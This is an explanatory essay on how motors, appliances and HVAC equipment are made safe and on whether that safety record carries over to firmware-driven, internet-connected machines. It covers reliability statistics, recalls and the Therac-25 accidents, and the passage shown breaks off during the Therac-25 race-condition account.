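# Does the safety engineering of motors, appliances and HVAC carry over to software-controlled, internet-connected machines?

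## How motors, appliances and HVAC equipment are made safe, and what connection changes

Manufacturers, test laboratories and regulators have worked for more than a century to make electric motors, household appliances and HVAC equipment (heating, ventilation, air conditioning and, in practice, refrigeration) safe. They have relied mostly on physical devices such as fuses, earth wires, guards and switches that open when something gets too hot. Many of these machines now also contain a small computer and an internet connection, through which an owner, a manufacturer or an intruder can change what the machine does. Engineers disagree about how much the older safety record still proves about these connected machines.

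An ordinary electric fan heater has most of the older devices in one small box.

### What protects a fan heater

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to injury, fire or other loss. The hazards of a fan heater, which blows room air over a hot element, include an element that stays on too long, a metal case that has become live, and a fan blade within reach of a finger. A safety function is an action that prevents or limits one specific hazard, such as cutting the power above a set temperature.

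Most of the protective parts guard against fire. The thermostat is a control, not a protective part. It switches the element on and off to hold the room near a chosen temperature, the setpoint. If the thermostat sticks, a curtain falls over the outlet or the fan stops, the element keeps heating and the heat cannot escape. A thermal cut-out should then open the circuit. It usually contains a disc of two bonded metals that expand at different rates, so the disc bends as it warms and, at a fixed temperature, snaps apart the contacts that carry the element's current. This involves no software. Standards Malaysia's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2005), a national copy of the main international appliance standard, defines a thermal cut-out as a device whose setting the user cannot alter.

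Many cut-outs close again once the heater has cooled. ACHR News, a trade paper for heating and cooling contractors, reports that in electric heaters with no other protection, persistent overheating can make the cut-out open and close repeatedly until its contacts weld together. Nobody in the building may notice that the protection has gone. A thermal fuse protects against this because it is a cut-out that works only once, with a link inside that melts or gives way and stays open. Sunbeam fits both kinds in one of its convection heaters and tells buyers to replace the heater if the fuse ever opens. The same heater has a tip-over switch, which cuts the power when the heater tilts past a certain angle. This switch is an interlock, a device that physically or electrically prevents an action until a condition is met. In this case, it prevents heating until the heater is upright.

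Insulation protects people from electric shock, and a second barrier protects them if it fails. In a class I appliance, the second barrier is an earth wire connected to the metal parts people can touch. If a live wire comes loose inside and touches the case, current flows to earth and a fuse or breaker in the house cuts off the power. A class II appliance has a second layer of insulation instead of an earth wire. By 2004, more than twenty countries, including Germany, India and the United Kingdom, had ruled out the older design with one layer of insulation and no earth wire, though Canada still permits it for 120-volt plug-in household heaters. A grille keeps fingers off the fan, and testers check its gaps with a jointed probe about the size of a finger.

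### Motors and refrigeration circuits

Larger machines have the same problem with heat. A jammed motor draws several times its normal current, and the heat can soon destroy the insulation on its windings. In a common type of overload relay, the motor's current warms a strip of bonded metals roughly as fast as it warms the windings. When the strip bends far enough, it opens the circuit that holds the motor's main switch closed, and the motor stops. Small motors often have this protection built in. Oriental Motor's *Cooling Fan* describes a similar strip that cuts power to a jammed fan and lets it restart later. Guards keep hands away from belts and blades, and many have an interlock that stops the motor when someone opens them.

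Refrigeration equipment also has to be protected against high pressure. A compressor squeezes refrigerant vapour, the vapour gives up its heat in a condenser and turns to liquid, and the liquid evaporates in the cold cabinet. If the condenser's fan fails, the heat stays in the refrigerant and the pressure climbs. A high-pressure switch, in its simplest form a diaphragm pushing against a spring, then stops the compressor by opening its electrical circuit. On many systems a relief valve vents the gas if the switch does not act. A low-pressure switch stops the compressor when refrigerant has leaked away.

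### How a product comes to count as safe

The method behind these parts changes little from product to product. A standards committee lists the hazards, which IEC (2020), the latest edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's general appliance standard, limits to those that are "reasonably foreseeable". For each hazard, the designer picks a safe state, the condition the machine should enter when something goes wrong. For a heater, that is power off, but cutting power to a freezer full of food or a boiler in winter causes a loss of its own. The designer then looks for protection that does not depend on the part it guards against. In the strict sense, independent protection shares no software, sensor or network with the controller. Without that separation, one cause can disable a controller and its backup together, or many units at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

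In single-fault testing, testers disable one component at a time and check whether the product stays safe. *Standards Update Notice* (2024), from the testing company Intertek, describes Canadian rules for room heaters, in force since June 2025, that combine several faults. Testers stall the fan, bypass the self-resetting cut-outs and switch the heater on. If a one-shot device, such as a fuse, stops the overheating, they time how long it takes to act, repeat the test on three more heaters and keep the longest time. Then they bypass every cut-out and control, stall the fan again, and run the heater for that longest time plus five seconds. No flames may come out. The purpose is to ensure that the heater isn't already burning when the fuse opens. Other tests run a portable heater while it is overturned on felt-covered softwood, or with its air outlet as close to a wall as it will go without tripping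 the cut-out.

According to Electronic Design's *The Impact of EN 60335 on Electrical Appliance Safety*, appliances with protective electronics are also tested with two faults present, a first fault elsewhere and a second in the protective circuit, while the rules for computers and medical equipment require only single-fault tests.

A laboratory does these type tests on a sample, not on every heater that leaves the factory, and the approval then covers every unit of the same design. Under the text that Standards Malaysia adopted, testers put one appliance through nearly the whole sequence, as the manufacturer supplied it and with any user-adjustable control at its worst setting.

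Approved products still fail, and much of the safety tradition comes from those failures. Lee (2018), an electrical engineer at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator for household goods, called thermal protection "a critical last line of defense" and described a case where it failed. From the early 1990s, manufacturers recalled more than a million drip coffeemakers. Years of warmth had altered the thermal fuses inside, and commission staff believed that this ageing either raised the temperature at which the fuses opened or bypassed the mechanism. Underwriters Laboratories, which writes many American product standards, responded with a test that ages a fuse under load on a heated surface, and the new coffeemaker requirements took effect in 1993 and 1994.

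Bathroom exhaust fans had the same problem. Lee's team tested motors from fans that a military housing authority had replaced after many failures. The motors had passed the relevant standards, yet when the rotor jammed, some fuses opened late or never opened, and some motors got hot enough to ignite. A fan run for a few minutes at a time may heat its fuse repeatedly without opening it, and this repeated heating may damage the fuse in a way that a test on a new sample would miss.

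Heating equipment has a decent and improving safety record, but it still kills people. CPSC's *Keep Warm and Safe This Winter* (2026) estimates that portable heaters, including electric ones, were involved in about 1,600 US fires a year from 2020 to 2022, with 70 deaths and 150 injuries a year. Fireplaces and chimneys were involved in nearly ten times as many fires but fewer than half as many deaths. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Residential Building Heating Fire Trends (2014-2023)* estimates that there were 27,900 home heating fires of all kinds in 2023, with 115 deaths, and that such fires fell 31 percent over the decade. Part of the reason people still die is how they use the equipment. The U.S. Fire Administration found human error behind many portable-heater fires.

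Heaters are still being recalled. In June 2026 the American company Vornado recalled about 255,000 small fan heaters that had been on sale since 2013. According to CPSC's *Vornado Air Recalls SRTH Small Room Tower Heaters Due to Fire Hazard* (2026), the fan blade can come off its shaft, the heater then overheats, and melted parts can catch fire if the cut-off or fuse acts too late. Vornado had received eight reports of fire. The Canadian tests simulate this same fault, a stopped fan. In October 2026 DREO recalled about 338,800 ceramic heaters after 17 reports of units igniting, according to CPSC's *Electric Heaters* (2026).

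### The same heater, connected

A smart heater has the same element and fan, but a microcontroller, a computer on a single chip, does the thermostat's job. It compares the reading from a temperature sensor with the setpoint and opens or closes a relay. Its program, called firmware, is stored in the device. A radio connects the board to the home's wireless network. When the owner taps "on" in a phone app, the app sends the command through the manufacturer's servers to the heater, and the microcontroller closes the relay. The manufacturer can also use this connection to update the firmware and change how the heater behaves.

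Each of these parts introduces something the older tests did not cover. Once a machine has a microcontroller, it is cheap to use it for protection as well as control. A safety function that a metal disc used to perform can become a few lines of code on the same chip, relying on the same sensor as the control function. Appliance standards have had rules for such code for some time, and they distinguish software that backs up other protection from software that is the only thing preventing a hazard.

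Older rules relied quite heavily on someone being in the room. *Safety of household and similar electrical appliances* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2007) requires makers of radiant heaters with glowing elements to warn buyers against using a timer or any other device that switches the heater on automatically, because a heater that is covered or badly placed could start a fire. A phone app is such a device, and the person using it may be in another city.

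The manufacturer's servers add a common cause of failure. A worn thermostat in one house does not affect the one next door, but a faulty server command, or an attacker with a stolen administrator's password, can affect every connected heater of that model on the same evening. A type test does not cover this because it tests one heater in one room.

After a software update, the product in the home may no longer match the sample that was tested. A mechanical heater stays fairly close to its "as supplied" condition for years, apart from ageing, but a connected heater may have run several firmware versions since it was tested. In a note to its appliance standard, IEC (2006) asked testers to repeat the relevant tests after a software change if the change could influence the results for protective electronic circuits. Somebody has to judge this for each update, and a small error in that judgement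 reaches the whole fleet.

In its 2018 request for public comment, *The Internet of Things and Consumer Product Hazards*, the CPSC sorted the problems into two groups. The first covers products that are hazardous by design from the day of delivery, for example because they allow risky remote operation. The commission regarded work on such products as in many ways traditional. The second covers what it named hazardization, in which a product that was safe when the consumer obtained it becomes hazardous, once connected to a network, through "malicious, incorrect, or careless changes to operational code". The commission called this a non-traditional area for itself and for industry.

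Its best-known example is a cooktop whose heating elements someone turns on remotely, creating a fire or burn hazard in an unattended kitchen. Strictly, this belongs with remote operation, since the cooktop's code may be unchanged and working as designed. A robot vacuum cleaner that suddenly runs much faster after a firmware change fits the definition better. The commission also imagined a home security system that fails to download an update properly and shuts down, disabling the smoke alarms. All of these examples were hypothetical in 2018, and the commission used the notice to ask the public whether any real incidents had occurred.

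Some have since occurred in heaters. Atomi recalled about 99,400 smart heaters in July 2024 because, according to CPSC's *Atomi Recalls Smart Heaters Due to Fire and Burn Hazards* (2024), they could turn on without user input. Atomi had one report of this and none of injury. CPSC's *GoveeLife and Govee Smart Electric Space Heaters Recalled* (2024) covers a larger recall that November, of about 512,500 units that failed the voluntary American heater standard, with "an overheating and fire risk from wireless control features". The firms had 113 reports of overheating, including seven fires. CPSC attributes neither recall to an intruder, and it does not explain why the Govee heaters' own cut-outs, if they had them, failed to prevent the fires. These reports also don't establish that connected heaters are worse than ordinary ones, since Vornado's heaters, for which CPSC mentions no wireless features,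 had eight fires.

### The two positions

On one view, the safety record of older equipment is little evidence about connected machines, because it depends on conditions that software and networks remove. Leveson (2003), a specialist in software safety, set out much of this case in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, years before smart heaters went on sale. Nuclear engineers arrive at very low accident probabilities by assuming that separate barriers fail independently because they work on different physical principles. Leveson argues that replacing physical devices with software invalidates this assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller fails dangerously once in a thousand years and its backup fails to act once in every thousand times it is needed. If the two are independent, both fail together about once in a million years. If one cause can defeat both, the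 figure may be nearer once in a thousand years.

In the next step, engineers investigate accidents, fix the causes and write the fixes into standards, as they did with the coffeemakers. Leveson notes that this works very well for airliners and nuclear plants because their basic designs change extremely slowly. Connected machines may not have that stability, because their firmware can change every month.

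Leveson's last point is that accidents can happen when no component has failed. At an English chemical plant, programmers were told to make the computer respond to any fault by leaving all the controls as they were and sounding an alarm. A sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst to a reactor and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer froze the controls with the water still low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve. Every component worked as specified, so testing the failure of each component in turn would not have revealed the problem. An intruder makes this worse because a person can search for a combination of conditions that the tests left out and repeat it on every unit, whereas worn parts fail more or less at random.

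Defenders of the older protections argue that they respond to physical conditions, whatever the cause. A thermal cut-out opens at the same temperature whether the cause is dust, a jammed bearing, a bad update or an attacker, and the relief valve in the English reactor also opened. Connection adds new ways to reach a hazard, but for most appliances the hazards are still the few familiar ones of fire, shock and moving parts. The worst that hostile code can do to a fan heater is roughly to hold the element on and stop the fan, and laboratories already test both with the self-resetting cut-outs bypassed. On this view, the tests never relied on the controller working correctly, so it hardly matters who wrote its program.

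The best early example of a hardware safeguard withstanding a software attack is a 2011 experiment on an HP laser printer. Researchers at Columbia University had complete control of the printer's software but could not start a fire. They rewrote the firmware so that the fuser, the hot part that fixes toner to paper, would heat continuously. The paper turned brown and began to smoke, but a thermal breaker shut the printer down, apparently for good, before the paper caught fire, according to LWN's *Printer vulnerabilities via firmware update*. HP responded to alarmed press coverage by saying that the breaker "cannot be overcome by a firmware change", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Can hackers really set fire to your printer?* (2011).

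That was one model from one manufacturer, and it had the breaker. Silicon UK's *HP Dismisses Malicious Printer Hijack Hack* reported that the researchers believed other printers might not have the same kind of switch.

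## What a long safety record proves and what it assumes

Manufacturers usually point to the years that whole product lines have run without serious harm. Engineers in functional safety, which deals with safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable parts working correctly, call this argument "proven in use". The argument is that a component is safe enough because it has run long enough without dangerous failure. Putting numbers on the argument makes it look very strong, and also makes its assumptions easier to see.

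### A million thermostats for a year

Suppose a million thermostats run for a year and none fails dangerously. Assume also that every thermostat has the same chance, λ, of failing dangerously in each hour, whatever its age. The probability of seeing no failures in T combined hours of running is then e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit on λ is the failure rate at which this probability is 5%. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/T.

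A million thermostats run for 8.76 billion hours in a year. If none of them fails in that time, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3.4 failures in ten billion hours, or about three chances in a million per year for a single thermostat. A year without failures doesn't mean the rate is zero, since a fleet that averages three failures a year would still have a year with none about one time in twenty.

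IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, defines four safety integrity levels. The strictest, SIL 4, allows a continuously running safety function less than one dangerous failure per hundred million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, calculate that 300 million failure-free hours would support a SIL 4 claim with 95% confidence, and 460 million with 99%. The million thermostats would together run 300 million hours in twelve and a half days.

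Twelve days is too short. Many small programs count milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which returns to zero after 49.7 days. If a thermostat's code mishandled the reset and left the heating on, the fleet would reach its 300 million failure-free hours in the second week, and every thermostat that had started on the same day would fail together on day fifty. The formula treats a million thermostats running for twelve days as equivalent to one thermostat running for 34,000 years, which is right only if the failure rate is constant. Ageing also changes the failure rate, but more gradually, as it did in the coffeemaker fuses.

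Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar bound using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer revises a starting belief as evidence comes in. An observer who knows nothing about a program beforehand and sees it run for a time t₀ without failure should put the chance of it running for a further time t without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After a year without failure, the thermostat fleet therefore has an even chance of a second such year, and the chance of no failure stays at 95% or above for only the next nineteen days. A stronger prediction from the same record requires prior knowledge of the software.

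### Conditions on the record

The formula also requires that someone noticed and recorded every failure, including any that another fault concealed. Records for household products fall far short of this. If a heater's thermostat sticks and the cut-out opens, the owner may see only that the heater works badly and throw it away, and the maker never hears of the fault. The thermostat's record then looks clean because the cut-out hid the failure. When a maker reuses control software in a machine without the protection that hid its faults, the new machine has those uncounted faults too, as happened with the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine.

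An internet connection may help makers compile a safety record. A connected heater can report its running hours, temperatures and firmware version to its maker, and few makers of mechanical heaters ever had records that good.

A protective device's record has to be measured in demands, the occasions on which it had to act, rather than in hours of service. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that a household fuse carries current all day but only rarely has to break the circuit. Years of carrying current are no evidence that it will open. If a device has worked on every demand, the 95% upper limit on its chance of failing when needed is about 3 divided by the number of demands. If a thousand of a million heaters overheated last year and every cut-out opened, that limit is about 3 in 1,000, however many hours the other heaters ran. The fuses in the bathroom fans that Lee's team tested had probably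 spent years in service with almost no demands.

Past and future use must also match. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs must follow an identical distribution, not just a similar one. A physical example that Leveson takes from an Air Force handbook shows why. Engineers designed the counterweights of a missile silo's elevator to raise a fuelled missile, but didn't consider that crews would sometimes have to lower one that was still fuelled. On the first operation with a fuelled missile, the drive held until the last five feet, then the missile dropped and destroyed the silo.

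Hidden dependencies are hard to find because engineers may not know that a condition matters. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to make sure that a program did not use GPS signals, and assured assessors that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation without failure would not have revealed the dependency, because the signal had always been there.

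### One flaw in every unit

The 3/T formula treats each thermostat as a separate experiment. If each of the million units has a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously in a year, independently of the others, the maker should expect one failure a year.

If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a single flaw, such as a faulty update, makes all million units fail, the expected number of failures rises by 1,000 a year. But there is a 99.5% chance (0.999⁵) that no such flaw occurs in five years. The maker would then record about five scattered failures, as in the first calculation, and see nothing unusual.

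A fleet counts as one unit when a shared flaw could make every machine fail at once. A million thermostats running for a year provide one year of evidence about such a flaw, and it would take about 3,000 years without a failure to bring the 95% upper limit on its yearly chance of occurring down to one in a thousand. Someone who began 10% sure that a flaw with that yearly chance of causing failure existed should still be 9.96% sure after the five clean years.

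In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until its first failure would take 1,141,550 years on average. Running ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years, and these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

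Mass-produced goods avoid that difficulty, since a million thermostats would accumulate the same running time in about fourteen months. But Butler and Finelli's other argument, about independence, still applies to them. Designers had hoped to reach very high reliability by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for a century and would most likely see no joint failure. Still assuming independence, they would overstate the time between joint failures by a factor of about a thousand.

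Different programmers make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

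Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical failures are independent when the parts sit in separate boxes with separate power supplies and adequate shielding. They reject that assumption for design flaws in both hardware and software. In a heater, a second overheat check would have very little independence from the first if the same team wrote both and they ran on the same chip and read the same sensor.

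Littlewood and Strigini's solution is to design the rest of the system so that safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. Guidelines for British nuclear plants at the time didn't let engineers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the required reliability. Littlewood and Strigini later wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their basic message still held, but that they had never meant to set one limit for all systems. Faster computers had made much larger simulated tests practical, and the doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment.

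### Updates and intruders

A clean safety record is evidence only about the code that was running at the time. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can do unlimited damage to reliability, and that the only way to trust a repaired program is to run it for a long time. They cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of running. They add that in some such systems, repairs eventually became as likely to make things worse as better.

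Monthly updates do little harm to the simple calculation, because each version still collects about 730 million hours across the million thermostats, which gives a limit of about four failures in a billion hours. The greater risk is a shared flaw, which any release could introduce. If one release in 10,000 contains a flaw that strikes every unit, twelve releases a year bring the annual risk to 1.2 in a thousand, slightly above the figure in the example. A maker can catch flaws that appear quickly by sending each release to a few thousand homes first, but that trial would have to last fifty days to catch the millisecond counter flaw.

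Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for judging a maker's record of good releases. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five years of flawless monthly releases, that chance is 61/62, which leaves a 1.6% chance that the next release is bad. A maker with good tests and careful reviewers can argue for a better figure, but that argument rests more on the tests and reviews than on the record.

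An intruder deliberately breaks the assumption that future inputs will match past ones. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The engineer who adopts the software may not know that this mode exists, and the maintainer's records usually leave it out because it isn't part of normal operation. Ladkin and Littlewood use this example to show why past and future inputs must match exactly, and they note that a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the software out of action almost continually.

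The failure rate in the 3/T formula is an average over ordinary use. An intruder may begin with an input that ordinary use would produce once in a million years. Makers of heating and cooling equipment have little reason to treat such intruders as hypothetical after the attacks on European supermarket refrigeration in October and November 2026.

### The rules for claiming proven in use

Appliance makers mostly follow their own standards, so few heaters have to meet IEC 61508's conditions for a proven-in-use claim. The conditions are still useful for judging how much a product's operating history proves, because the committee that wrote them had to decide when that history may replace a rigorous design process.

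Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* reprints the IEC's 2005 explanation of the rules in the first edition. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or close enough. If they differ, the engineer must show by analysis and testing that undiscovered design faults are unlikely enough. The failure data must be adequate, and the assessor must consider how complex and how new the component is. Even if the claim succeeds, the designer must still estimate random hardware failures and specify what the system does when it detects a fault.

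The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), from an industry group that promotes the standard, lists the records a user must hold to claim that a device is proven in use, including hours in service, a formal system that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, evidence that the application is clearly comparable, and the firmware's revision history. Most makers could probably supply the hours, but separating dangerous failures from safe ones is much harder because somebody has to examine the failed device.

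The IEC went further for software. Its *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) allows proven-in-use claims for existing software only at SIL 1 and SIL 2. SIL 2 corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, a claim about 3,000 times weaker than the one the thermostat fleet seemed to support. According to the standard's notes, hidden internal states can make software behave differently under identical recorded conditions. The notes add that a proven-in-use claim may be difficult where the inputs are analogue measurements or a clock, and a smart thermostat's main inputs are temperature and time.

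Some specialists think the guidance still made the argument look too easy. Ladkin and Littlewood called the statistical annex of the 2010 edition sparse and sometimes misleading. They reported that many developers wanted to "put in the numbers" from their operating logs and read off a safety level, but thought this generally wouldn't work. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the third edition, the committee has revised the annex, adding explanations and examples, and voting closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects the full third edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. Apart from requirements at the hazard and risk analysis stage, the series leaves malicious action to separate security standards, so an engineer could meet every proven-in-use condition with records that contain nothing about intruders.

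### Building doubt into the calculation

Statisticians have since looked for ways to use a clean record without simply assuming independence. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from the few beliefs an assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that the software meets its target. It then finds the most pessimistic answer consistent with those beliefs.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor include a degree of doubt about whether the tests were independent, then work out how unreliable the software could still be after a test with no failures. In their example, a protection system for a nuclear plant, the usual independence assumption could make the result "extremely optimistic". If failures come in clusters, software can fail far too often and still be very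 likely to pass a long test.

A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), finds that in some circumstances more failure-free testing eventually lowers confidence, and that in some scenarios a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. A long clean run may mean that the software is good, or that the tests were too alike to reach its weak points. A few scattered failures are evidence that the tests did reach those points. The paper also finds that each failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed to support the original claim.

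These papers bound the chance of failure per run. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) derives worst-case values for the probability that the software will keep running without failure, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. Even with these results, somebody assessing a heater fleet would still have to judge how likely a shared flaw is, and the fleet's record contains almost no information about that.

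### Accidents in which nothing fails

All these calculations count failures, but some accidents, like the one at the English chemical plant, involve none. Leveson explains this by treating safety as a property of the whole system that depends on how its parts, users and surroundings interact. Reliability concerns only whether a component meets its specification, so a perfectly reliable component can be dangerous if the specification is wrong.

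Leveson argues in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* that software accidents usually happen because the people who wrote the specification misunderstood the machine or left out a situation, and almost never because the program departed from its specification. In one F-16, a test pilot commanded the landing gear up while the aircraft was standing on the runway, and the computer raised it because nobody had specified a check for weight on the wheels. A mathematical proof that the code met its specification would not have found the omission.

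Leveson also describes a case in which people treated a clean record as proof. Before a Titan rocket launch in 1999, risk analysts considered only problems that had occurred on earlier launches. They rated the preparation of a software constant as low risk because it had never caused trouble. That step contributed to the loss of the mission, which left an $800 million satellite in a useless orbit and wasted a $433 million launcher.

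A connected heater could have an accident of this kind. Its firmware might return it to its previous setting after a power cut, which most owners would want. If a storm cuts the power while the heater is on, and the owner hangs washing over it and goes out, the heater will start when the power returns. No component has failed, so a log of component failures would contain no warning.

Evidence from aviation supports Leveson's other argument, that learning from accidents suits slowly changing technology. Leveson reports that when airlines introduced computerised flight controls and screen-based cockpits, accident rates rose on the new aircraft and pilots made different kinds of mistakes. The earlier lessons still held but covered less of what could go wrong.

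Leveson's examples come mostly from aircraft, missiles and chemical plants, which have far more interacting parts than a fan heater. Leveson also calls the component-based approach very effective where component failures are the main cause of accidents. In an ordinary heater, most dangerous faults are component failures, such as a stopped fan. The argument becomes more important when the heater can be controlled by a phone, a home automation system and a manufacturer's server, because the designers of those systems may never have discussed the heater with one another.

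### The record of a metal disc

Defenders of the older protections can accept most of this and still reply that a thermal cut-out's safety record rests on physics, which has not changed. The cut-out should also open in the washing example.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why a safety record is easier to extend to new conditions for physical parts than for software. A mechanical part usually responds smoothly to a known stress, so an engineer can test it under harsher conditions than it will meet in use and be fairly confident that it will work in milder ones. Software doesn't respond smoothly. It fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so a program that survives an extreme input may fail on an ordinary one.

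Suppose each heater in the earlier example also has an independent cut-out that fails once in 10,000 demands. If the shared flaw held a million heaters on, about 100 would have no working protection, instead of a million. Averaged over the years, the flaw would add one such heater per decade instead of 1,000 per year. A test laboratory could show with 95% confidence that cut-outs are this reliable by running 30,000 demands without a failure.

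The reply holds only if the cut-out is still there and independent of the software. The demands on it also have to resemble those in its safety record. A self-resetting cut-out in an ordinary heater may open a few times in its life. If bad code holds the element on and the cut-out opens every five minutes, it opens 288 times a day. Its contacts may then weld shut, leaving the heater unprotected unless it also has a one-shot fuse. Cut-outs can also share a defect, as the coffeemaker fuses did, but those fuses aged over years in separate kitchens, which gave the maker and the regulator time to notice.

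### Renewing the evidence

If each release weakens the safety record, the maker needs a way to renew it that keeps up with monthly updates. Under the IEC's note, testers should repeat the relevant tests after a software change, which works only if someone can tell which tests are relevant. In regulated fields such as railways, an independent assessor has to examine each release that affects safety, which is thorough but slow.

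Cârlan, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Safety Factories*, propose automating much of the work. They start with the safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe, with evidence for each step. Engineers often keep it in documents separate from the code and update it by hand. Cârlan and colleagues want it in the same repository as the code, in a form that a computer can check. Engineers would record which parts of the program each safety claim depends on, so that a change to one part flags every claim that relies on it. A "safety build" would run alongside each software build and check that every claim still has enough evidence. Gaps could remain for a while during development, but everyone could see them.

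The paper is a two-page manifesto with no trial results, and one of its authors works for a company that sells a product along these lines. The method would detect a claim whose evidence is out of date, but not a hazard that nobody had included in the safety case, which is the kind of omission Leveson finds behind most software accidents. Some evidence also has to come from a laboratory, because tests such as stalling a fan or overturning a heater on felt can't be run in a software build.

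The amount of laboratory work each release needs depends largely on the heater's design. If the cut-out shares no software, sensor or power control with the thermostat, the maker could use the recorded dependencies to show that an update doesn't affect it, and the stalled-fan results would still apply. If the overheat protection is part of the thermostat's firmware, the maker would have to justify it again whenever that code changed, possibly with new heating tests.

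## The Therac-25 and the Therac-20: the same software with and without hardware interlocks

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 radiotherapy machines show what can happen when a manufacturer reuses software but removes the hardware that protected people from its errors. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, developed the Therac-20 with the French firm CGR, then designed the Therac-25 alone and reused part of the older program. The two machines come close to a natural experiment, in which one factor changes without a researcher's intervention and much else stays the same. Nobody officially investigated the accidents that followed. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account and draws on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

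### Two beams from one machine

Both machines accelerate electrons and can treat a patient in two ways. For shallow tumours, the electrons go straight into the body. For deeper ones, they first strike a target, which produces X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbs so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needs about a hundred times as much electron current as electron treatment.

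In the Therac-25, the parts for each treatment sit on a turntable. The electron position puts magnets in the path of a low-current beam to spread it over the treatment area. The X-ray position puts a target and filter in the path of a high-current beam. A third position holds only a mirror and a light, which show the operator where the beam will fall, and the beam should be off while the turntable is there. The main hazard is running the high current for X-rays with the turntable in either of the other positions, because a narrow and extremely intense electron beam can then reach the patient.

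AECL and CGR had built the Therac-20 around an older CGR accelerator, the Sagittaire, which clinics had already used without a computer. The computer added convenience, but the hardware could still run safely without it. Independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks enforced safe operation of the rest of the machine. If the program set up the beam wrongly, the circuits kept it from starting.

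AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the outset and decided not to duplicate all of the Therac-20's hardware safety devices. The Therac-25's software turned the turntable, read three small switches to determine its position, and controlled whether the beam could start. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from the program of an earlier X-ray machine, the Therac-6. AECL also reused Therac-20 routines for electron treatment.

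### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines massively overdosed six patients. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, and a whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it. The table gives the estimates that Leveson and Turner collected.

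| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Probably software |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Skin ulcer, later repaired by surgery | Unknown |
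| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months | Data-entry error |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died after three weeks | Data-entry error |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died in April | Counter error |

In the first Tyler accident, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. She pressed the return key several times to keep the other values, and the screen showed that the beam was ready. When she started it, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units of dose instead of the 202 she had requested. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, and a single key resumed treatment, so she pressed it. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the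 beam came on again. The operator could neither see nor hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

The dose was so high that the beam saturated the chambers measuring it, which made the reading falsely low. The operator was the last protection left, and she was relying on that reading.

### The eight-second race

The Therac-25 ran several tasks at once that exchanged information through shared variables. When an operator chose a type of beam, the program stored the choice in two bytes. One task read one byte and moved the turntable to match. Another task read the other byte, loaded the matching beam settings and then set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.

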